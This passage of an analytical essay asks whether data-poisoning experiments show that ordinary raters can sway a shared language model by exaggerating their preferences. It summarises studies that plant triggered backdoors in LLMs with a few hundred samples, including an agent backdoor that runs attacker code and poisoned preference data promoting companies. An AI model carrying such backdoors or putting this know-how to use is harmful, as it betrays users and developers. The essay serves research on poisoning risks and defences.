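# Do data-poisoning experiments tell us how much ordinary raters can sway a shared AI model by misreporting their preferences?

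## What is the difference between poisoning a model and exaggerating a preference?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, it learns to continue a very large collection of documents, most of them from the public web. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. People then judge answers the model has written, and further training moves it towards the answers they liked. A *shared model* serves many people, and many people's data shapes its behaviour in this way. Its *principals* are the people or groups whose preferences it should serve. A *rater* is anyone whose judgements enter the training, such as a paid labeller or a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window.

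A saboteur can try to influence a shared AI model by planting material in its training data, while a rater can try to do so by overstating her preferences in the ratings that the developers asked for. Experiments on planted material have produced alarming results, but those results may not apply to raters who exaggerate.

### How ratings become behaviour

Raters produce *preference data* in two forms. In a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an approval, the rater sees a single answer and gives it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Research on the quality of these labels has mostly assumed that they come from contracted, professional annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes also using side-by-side choices from ordinary, unvetted users, and filtering or weighting those users by how they choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker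 model.

The standard route from comparisons to behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a rater prefers A with probability

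$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

A has an even chance of being chosen when its score equals B's, a 73% chance when its score is 1 higher, and a 95% chance when its score is 3 higher. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Then they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

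Newer methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than the starting model did. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs no matched pairs. It raises the probability of each answer that got a thumbs-up and lowers that of each answer that got a thumbs-down. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice is unpaired.

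Developers usually train the reward model on ratings pooled from many people, without data on who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited data and a scoring function free to take any form, Bradley–Terry training on pooled ratings ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which here means the average rate at which an answer beats the other answers. That rate is itself an average over raters, so simple averaging is a reasonable first approximation of what happens to one person's ratings. It is only approximate because a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a rating of one answer also shifts the scores of answers that nobody rated.

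### Planting samples and shading ratings

*Data poisoning* is when someone adds samples to training data to change the trained model in a way they want. For example, a kettle maker might publish several hundred web pages of invented praise for its kettle, hoping that developers will collect the pages and that their chatbots will then recommend it. Everything in the training set that the kettle maker did not supply is *clean data*.

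A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Suppose a contractor writes training examples for a coding assistant, and in a few of them the program mentions a certain bank and the sample code leaves out the password check. The finished assistant writes sound code for everyone except that bank. The missing check is the backdoor and the bank's name is the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents, however much clean data the models trained on. Their attacker can alter a fixed number of training samples in any way, and needs the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent so that routine testing misses the change.

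*Strategic misreporting* is reporting preferences other than one's own to get a model closer to what one wants. A user may enjoy a chatbot's jokes, notice that the joking answers tend to run long, and give every joke a thumbs-down to get shorter answers. *Exaggeration* is a milder and probably more familiar form, in which the person keeps the true direction of a preference but overstates its strength. Someone who wants the shared flat at 21 degrees says 25. A user who would like slightly fewer warnings gives a thumbs-down to every answer that contains one, even when he was glad of the warning.

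In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model misreported preferences mathematically. Developers give each labeller a fixed set of prompts and answer pairs. An honest labeller chooses between answers with probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for her own scores, while a strategic labeller chooses as if she had different scores. A labeller controls only her labels, not the prompts or the answers.

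A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer, so she exaggerates by choosing more consistently than her true preference would lead her to. Suppose her true score for blunt answers is 1 higher than for gentle ones. Under the formula, she would pick the blunt answer about 73 times in 100, because her preference is mild. If she picks it all 100 times, her record looks like that of someone with a much stronger preference for bluntness.

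Read literally, the definition of data poisoning also covers a rater who exaggerates her preferences, since she too supplies data in order to change the model, and some writers group the two together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) puts misreporting annotators under a heading that also names poisoning, and elsewhere uses the phrase "strategic data poisoning" for bidders who distort their bids to influence how a future auction will work. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish the two cases. They contrast the self-interested labellers they study with the adversaries in a separate line of research, who corrupt some fraction of the data. The two lines of research use different mathematics.

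### What a lie is worth under averaging

Suppose ten raters set a model's bluntness on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developers take the mean of their reports. Nine raters want 5 and say so. The tenth wants 7. If she reports 7, the mean is 5.2. If she reports 10, it is 5.5, so exaggerating brings the model 0.3 closer to her taste. If there were 1,000 raters and the other 999 reported 5, an honest 7 would give a mean of 5.002 and a report of 10 would give 5.005, so the same exaggeration would bring the model only 0.003 closer.

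With $n$ raters on this scale, nobody can shift the mean by more than $10/n$. If raters could type any number, the woman who wants 7 could report 2,005 and make the mean exactly 7, even with 1,000 raters. So averaging limits each rater's influence in proportion to their share of the ratings only if there is a limit on what they can submit.

A larger group also gives more raters a reason to report the most extreme score, though each such report moves the mean less. Suppose the other raters average 5. In a group of ten, a rater who wants a mean of 5.3 does best by reporting 8, because reporting 10 would push the mean past her target. In a group of 1,000, anyone who wants a mean above 5.005 does best by reporting 10.

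Under the median, the middle value when the reports are put in order, her lie gains her nothing. The median of nine 5s and a 7 is 5, and it stays 5 if the 7 becomes a 10. The same is true in a group of a thousand where everyone else reports 5. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 3, while two others give it 6, can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median remains 6. The median is *strategyproof* in this setting, which means that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A weaker property, *approximately incentive compatible*, allows a person to gain by misreporting, but only up to a small stated amount. A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far a rater's wish lies from the middle, so the honest 7 moves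 the model no more than the dishonest 10.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons in the simplest case, where every rater chooses between blunt and gentle answers and the reward model has one score for each type. The fitted probability that a rater prefers the blunt answer then equals the share of recorded choices that went to blunt answers. The rater who chooses the blunt answer 100 times instead of 73 adds 27 choices to that total. If ten raters make 100 comparisons each, she raises the share by 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000 raters, she raises it by 0.027 percentage points.

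### The argument from poisoned data to ordinary raters

An *influence bound* is a guaranteed limit on how much one contributor's data can change the trained model. One well-known form is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that changing one contributor's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. A *proportional influence bound*, such as the $10/n$ limit, makes the stronger assumption that a contributor's effect is no larger than their share of the data. People tend to expect this kind of limit for a model trained on millions of contributions, since any one of them should hardly matter.

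The poisoning experiments appear to refute that expectation, and from there an argument leads to ordinary raters:

1. A few hundred planted samples can implant a behaviour in a model, whatever the size of its training set.
2. One contributor can supply a few hundred samples.
3. So a proportional influence bound fails.
4. So no proportional influence bound can contain ordinary strategic raters.

Given the premises, 3 follows, because a bound must hold for every contributor and every kind of data, and one person with a few hundred well-chosen documents can break it. The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful. The bound could fail against someone who can write anything and still hold against someone who can only choose between A and B. Step 4 could still be true, but it would need its own support, such as evidence that a few hundred false labels can move a behaviour by much more than their share when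 thousands of other people have rated the same behaviour.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a neural network can learn a rule from a few consistent examples instead of averaging all its data. The training procedure also cannot distinguish a saboteur's samples from a dissatisfied user's. If a few hundred samples can teach a model what to do after a nonsense phrase, a few hundred might also teach it bluntness.

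I think the difference is that clean data contain a great deal of information about how blunt a model should be, but almost none about what should follow a nonsense phrase.

Bluntness is a *contested behaviour*, meaning that many other contributors' data also provide evidence about it, and those data counteract a lone rater's influence. Experiments are needed to find out whether this effect is strong enough.

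The unit also changes in Premise 2, from documents to comparisons. The documents planted by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens (word fragments), and the attacker assembled all of the text. A rater who supplies 250 comparisons chooses 250 times between two answers that the model wrote.

### Two threat models side by side

A *threat model* describes what a possible manipulator wants, knows and can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The table compares a person who plants a backdoor with a rater who exaggerates their preferences.

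| | Planting a backdoor | Exaggerating in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the model do something its developers and most users would reject | Bring the model's everyday behaviour closer to one's own taste |
| Means | Writes whole training samples, including the trigger | Chooses labels for answers the model wrote |
| Secrecy | Essential: the behaviour must stay hidden until the trigger appears | Little needed: a false rating looks like an unusual taste |
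| Number of people | One person or a small group is enough | Potentially every rater, each acting alone and often pulling in different directions |
| Behaviour sought | Uncontested: clean data hold almost no evidence about it | Contested: other raters' data bear on it directly |

Anyone who opened a poisoned document that breaks off into gibberish would see that something was wrong with it, so the attacker relies on nobody looking. A false rating can go unnoticed even when someone reads it. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference labels typically have no "true label" to check against, because annotators may legitimately want different things. A developer who sees a thumbs-down on a polite answer cannot tell whether the rater dislikes politeness strongly or mildly.

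Some people fall between poisoner and ordinary rater. A chat user writes the prompt as well as the rating, so he has more control over the data than the labeller in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and he could put the same odd phrase in every conversation he rates. A person with forty accounts has forty raters' share of the data. Voting theorists call a procedure *false-name-proof* if no one can benefit from taking part under several accounts, and Conitzer and colleagues consider this property relevant to internet voting. Someone who works through ratings may still be a poisoner. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors through RLHF.

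## What did the experiments with a small fixed number of poisoned samples show?

The argument about ordinary raters starts from the premise that a few hundred planted samples can implant a behaviour in a model, whatever the size of its training set. The main evidence comes from experiments published in October 2025 by Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked hard to poison, since 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

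### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier work had found efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

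The poisoned samples were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each one contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

The experiments measured *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

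The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the backdoor. The backdoors also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, and this pattern was clearest in the runs with 500.

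### Switching language and obeying harmful requests

Gibberish is a crude target, since the trigger only has to break the model. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more specific behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they started from a published snapshot of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, taken halfway through its training. They then resumed training and mixed in poisoned text.

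These experiments used three measures. *Attack success rate* is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model switches language. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it continues in English. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of prompts with a similar but different phrase on which it continues in English. A high value means the model has learned the exact trigger rather than something like it.

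The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch, the group of samples a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

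In another test, they gave Pythia a run of fully poisoned batches a quarter of the way through its training, at the halfway point and almost at the end. Four batches were enough to create a strong backdoor each time, however much clean text had come before. But at 1,024 samples per batch, that was about 4,000 poisoned samples. The number needed may be "near-constant" as the clean data grow, but 250 samples may not be enough for every behaviour or every way of mixing them in.

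Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and did the same with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples they needed. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

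For the Llama runs they fitted a formula that gives the attack success rate (ASR) from the size of the dataset, $n$, and the number of poisoned samples in it, $\beta$:

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}.$$

The exponent shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows, so after a few dozen poisoned samples the size of the dataset hardly matters. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results. Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. In the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate (how far each batch moves the parameters) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

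In the Llama experiments, the researchers matched every poisoned sample, in which the model obeys a harmful request, with exactly one clean sample in which it refuses such a request. The rest of the dataset was ordinary instruction data, so making the dataset a hundred times larger added only samples unrelated to harmful requests. The results show that irrelevant data do not dilute a backdoor. The researchers did not test the effect of a hundred times more refusals, which bears directly on contested behaviours.

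### How the backdoors faded

Some of the backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data alone. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further batches, and how fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples. In Llama, when all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean samples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

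Much less clean data was needed to counter the poisoning when that data addressed the poisoned behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by treating German answers as the bad behaviour to remove, and trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one poisoned with 90 samples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. In both, 100 corrective samples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective samples cut it to almost zero.

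About a hundred relevant clean samples weakened a backdoor that nearly 10,000 irrelevant ones had not prevented. The comparison is loose, because the relevant samples came after the poison and the irrelevant ones were mixed in with it. Still, it suggests that the content of clean data matters more than the amount.

### The conditions behind the result

The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The trigger did not occur in the clean data, and the attacker wrote the whole of each poisoned sample. The behaviours were also simple and easy to recognise: nonsense, a change of language, or an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse.

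The researchers also tested whether the attack would stay hidden by checking that the poisoned models still scored about as well on standard tests. They would have counted an attack as less successful if it changed the model's everyday behaviour, but a rater who exaggerates wants to change that behaviour. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a few hundred samples can shift everyday behaviour. If anything, they are weak evidence that these samples did not.

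Souly and colleagues write that "we do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", because they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the realistic later training a commercial model goes through. Their corrective-training tests were small imitations of that stage, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. They also note that they studied a narrow range of backdoors, and that an attacker might need more samples for more complex behaviours.

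### Later tests in fine-tuning

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold in supervised fine-tuning. Each poisoned sample paired a harmful request ending in a trigger word with a single word of agreement and no harmful content. With more than about 50 such samples, the two Llama models tested nearly always gave the word of agreement when the trigger appeared, and often went on to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. Dataset size (1,000 or 10,000 samples) and model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to give only the word of agreement.

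The trigger in these tests could be a common word as well as a rare one, which slightly loosens the condition about clean data. The word may appear often in clean samples, as long as it is rarely added to the end of a request.

Counting poisoned samples can mislead when many of them are alike. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned datasets that also raise a model's score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to use them. In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to label short texts as positive, neutral or negative, and the trigger was a topic instead of a phrase. With 100 distinct poisoned samples among the 10,000 training samples, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. With about 200 poisoned samples made by repeating or paraphrasing 50 texts, it succeeded less than 8% of the time. Wu and colleagues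 suggest that the 50 texts covered too little of the topic for the model to generalise. They ran each configuration once.

### A harder behaviour, after the full course of training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the end-to-end attack that Souly and colleagues had left as an open question. The two studies share two authors. The target was an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

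Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put each through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tested two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, and a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's machines.

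They gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try contained the malicious command, since an attacker needs only one. The table gives the results after all the training, from the smallest model to the largest. The document count in the last row is an estimate based on the average length of the poisoned documents in the other runs.

| Poisoned documents | Share of pretraining tokens | Success with the rare string | Success with the file path |
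|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0003% or less | 0.0% in both models tested | 0.0% in all three models |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% to 0.003% | 0.1% and 1.4% | 0.0% in both models tested |
| 50,000 | 0.01% to 0.07% | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% | no runs |
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% | 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack on the largest model was severe and persisted through later training. With the file path as trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final success rate on a single try was 50.9%. None of this later training contradicted the planted association, whereas Souly and colleagues designed their corrective samples to contradict the planted behaviour.

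The attack had almost no effect when poisoned samples were a small share of the data. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that it keeps a positive success rate down to 0.0005% of the data. At that share, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 32 tries each, or 0.07% of single tries, in one training run. The same model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. Every run with 250 poisoned documents ended with a success rate of zero.

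The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' study and roughly 200 in Hu and colleagues'. By token count, the fair comparison for 250 of the longer documents is therefore 2,500 of the shorter ones, and the runs with 2,500 reached 1.4% at best. Hu and colleagues also tested a more complicated behaviour, which the model had to keep through three further stages of training, while Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. They describe the near-constant number of poisoned documents as a finding about simpler behaviours.

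The runs with 50,000 documents don't show whether a larger fixed number would suffice for the harder behaviour, because the same count gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in three models with datasets of different sizes. The middle-sized model's success rate was higher with 50,000 documents than its average with ten times as many. Most of these are single runs, and chance has a large effect. Three runs of the largest model with the rare string at 0.1% gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered, since two styles at the same 0.1% share gave the largest model success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% with the file path.

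### Triggered poisoning of preference data

The experiments discussed so far poisoned text that the model learns to imitate. Raters instead contribute preference data, where researchers have also planted backdoors. In an early example, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the comparisons that train the reward model in RLHF.

In *PoisonBench*, first released in 2024, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models, mostly with DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the comparisons in a public dataset. The prompts in these comparisons ended with a short everyday question, which served as the trigger, and the preferred answers mentioned a certain company, politician or political topic. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models mentioned the target more often than clean models did, by an average that ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to about 82 points in another.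 Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly as clean ones did.

In a second attack, which comes closer to what a rater can do, Fu and colleagues took 5% of the pairs in another dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added the trigger to the prompt. Across the models, helpfulness on triggered prompts fell by 21 to 58 points, as scored by a separate reward model, while honesty fell by less than 12. A rater who only labels could swap the answers but not add the trigger.

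Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relation. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the carmaker Tesla as the target, the best fit was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share of the data and $f$ is the frequency with which answers mention Tesla. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. Their formula supports a more modest claim. At a share of 0.1% it puts the frequency at about 0.07% of answers, against 0.06% with no poison at all. At 3% it gives about 4.5%. The curve is steep, but it starts very low.

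The choice of trigger changed the outcome far more than that. With the same model, target company and 3% share, Fu and colleagues got an increase of about 6 points with the everyday question, about 7 with a word common in polite requests, and 97 with an out-of-place string. They note that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit their surroundings, as one would expect if clean data compete with ordinary-looking triggers.

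Wu and colleagues had limited success in 2026 despite using a large share of poison. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons in a DPO dataset so that the preferred answers to questions about artificial intelligence took a negative view of it. On new questions about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 1% to 7% in a model with 7 billion. Their attacks on supervised fine-tuning succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% poison, although those tasks were different and some were easier.

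The models did learn to prefer the poisoned answers. After training, each gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its rejected partner in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7% before. But this preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO may be responsible, because it rewards a wider gap in probability between two given answers, while supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the target answer. A model can widen the gap by making the rejected answer much less likely, without becoming likely to write the other one.

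These experiments don't show whether the effect of poisoning at this stage depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset, because they did not vary the two separately. Fu and colleagues changed the share within datasets of fixed size, so the number changed too. Wu and colleagues used a single share. Souly and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on poisoning after pretraining, including that of Rando and Tramèr and that of Fu and colleagues. An experiment could settle the question by holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed and adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with supervised fine-tuning. Their result makes it plausible that the number would matter here too, rather than the share, as long as the trigger stays out of the clean pairs. But the number needed might be large, since even poisoning a tenth of the dataset moved one of the two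 models in the DPO test by only 6 percentage points.

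## Does a small fixed number still suffice when there is no trigger?

The poisoners in these experiments all tied the planted behaviour to something in the prompt, such as a nonsense string, a file path or a topic. A rater who wants blunter answers in every conversation has no such trigger. Extra clean data failed to dilute the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but those data were irrelevant to the planted behaviour. The rater's influence depends on what happens when the clean data are relevant.

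### Votes with and without a trigger

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters have compared two styles of answer, A and B, 10,000 times and honestly chosen A 70% of the time. If someone then adds 250 votes for B, A has 7,000 votes out of 10,250, and its share falls to 68.3%. To produce an even split, that person would have to add 4,000 votes instead of 250, because A leads by 7,000 to 3,000.

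With a million honest comparisons and the same 70% preference for A, 250 opposing votes leave A's share at 69.98%, and an even split takes 400,000. In general, if A's share of $n$ honest comparisons is $p$, an even split takes $n(2p-1)$ opposing votes. That number grows in proportion to the honest data, so no fixed number of votes works at every scale.

Now suppose that the 250 votes all come from prompts containing an odd phrase that appears nowhere else. Let $r$ be A's lead over B in the Bradley–Terry scores on ordinary prompts, and let $\delta$ be the change that the phrase makes to that lead. Training looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

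$$7000\log\sigma(r)+3000\log\sigma(-r)+250\log\sigma(-r-\delta),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a lead into a probability. The first two terms come from the honest votes and the third from the planted ones. The honest votes settle $r$ at about 0.85. They have no bearing on $\delta$, which appears only in the third term, and the planted votes push it down as far as the training method allows. With a million honest votes the first two terms are a hundred times larger, and the third is exactly the same. On prompts with the phrase, the record is 250 votes to none for B in both cases.

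Without the trigger phrase, there is no $\delta$, so the 250 votes can only affect $r$, which also depends on all the other votes. They lower $r$ from 0.847 to 0.767 when there are 10,000 honest votes, but only to 0.846 when there are a million.

A real network doesn't start with a ready-made $\delta$. It needs some number of examples to learn to recognise the phrase and connect it with a change in behaviour, which would explain why Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 poisoned documents.

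### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help to create a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They built on earlier research showing that a model can pick up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text shows no sign of the trait. They told a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists.

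The fresh copy never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without being instructed to use German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt gave another name or no name.

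Longer training does not explain the result. A copy trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers, and one trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists gave them at most 4.0% of the time. The name was also essential. When the researchers removed all names from the data, the rate of German answers was 0% in each of nine settings. It was also 0% when they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. The clean data had to look like the poisoned data while lacking both the name and the trait.

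Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data and penalises large weights. Their model has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data alone cannot show which of them goes with German. The fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary chat prompts containing the trigger is

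$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned one. The penalty works like adding imaginary examples in which the trait is absent, $a$ for the task and $c$ for the trigger. A name is a much fainter signal than a whole task and needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. For illustration, the researchers use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$.

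With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, these values give $L$ of about 3%. Almost all the credit for the German goes to the task, because only 50 imaginary examples count against it, and a chat prompt without a list of numbers doesn't activate that association. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task rules the task out as the cause, so the credit shifts to the name and $L$ rises to 76%. However many clean examples there are, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$. This limit depends only on the number of poisoned examples, and is 77% for 5,000 and 14% for 250.

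The researchers do not apply the formula to a behaviour with no trigger, but that case is a short calculation. Without the trigger's weight, the poisoned and clean examples compete over the weight for the task alone, and the fraction of the trait that appears on prompts like those in training is

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+q\,n_c+a}.$$

Apart from the small constant $a$, this is the poisoned share of the relevant data. With 5,000 poisoned examples, that share is 4.8% if there are 100,000 clean examples and 0.5% if there are a million. So in the same simple model, the effect of poisoning depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples when there is a trigger and on their share of the data when there isn't.

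The model leaves out a good deal, including batches. In the experiments, a very small poisoned share did reduce the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. The model also doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists taught a Gemma model to answer Michael in German with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues offer it as a simplified hypothesis, and nearly all their evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models.

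### The same poison with the trigger removed

An appendix to the same work comes close to directly testing what a trigger contributes. Clarke and colleagues used a public dataset of risky financial advice as the poison. Fine-tuning a model on this advice also makes it give harmful or ill-intentioned answers to unrelated questions. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without clean data, meaning ordinary answers to general questions. In some runs, every poisoned example had a trigger in its *system prompt*, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One trigger was an instruction to be malicious and evil, and the other was a meaningless deployment tag.

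The table gives the share of coherent answers that a judge model scored as misaligned, as a range over two to four runs. The original model's share was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | none | none | – | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| 1,500 | none | 30,000 | – | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | instruction to be malicious | 30,000 | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |
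| 6,000 | meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7% to 43.5% | at most 3.6% |

Without a trigger, 1,500 bad examples had a clear effect when used alone but no visible effect when mixed with 30,000 ordinary ones. The pretraining experiments planted a backdoor with one-sixth as many documents. With a trigger, the same clean data removed the misalignment from ordinary prompts but not from prompts containing the trigger.

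The row with the malicious instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trigger is itself a request for bad behaviour. The runs with the meaningless tag avoid that problem, but they had four times as many poisoned examples. The clean data contained little or nothing about finance, but they did contain examples of the assistant's general behaviour, which the test questions measured. If a rater wants to change an assistant's general manner, other people's ratings on all sorts of subjects might work in the same way.

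### Praise for one company over its rival

Changing a behaviour for everyone does not always require a large share of the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) asked whether people could influence language models by posting comments on public websites. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each rivalry, they repeated 40 of these in the pretraining text until they made up a chosen share of all tokens. They measured how often the model gave a favourable answer a higher probability than the same answer with the two names swapped, on questions not in the training text. Models trained without the poison did so 52% to 55% of the time, showing hardly any preference.

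The researchers trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 points at every size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had trained on twenty times as much text, so the same share amounted to about 520,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

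The effects of the poison's share of the training data and the number of poisoned tokens are easier to tell apart when the results are paired by the approximate number of poisoned tokens. In each row below, the larger model trained on about nine to eleven times as much clean text as the smaller one, and its poisoned share was a tenth as large.

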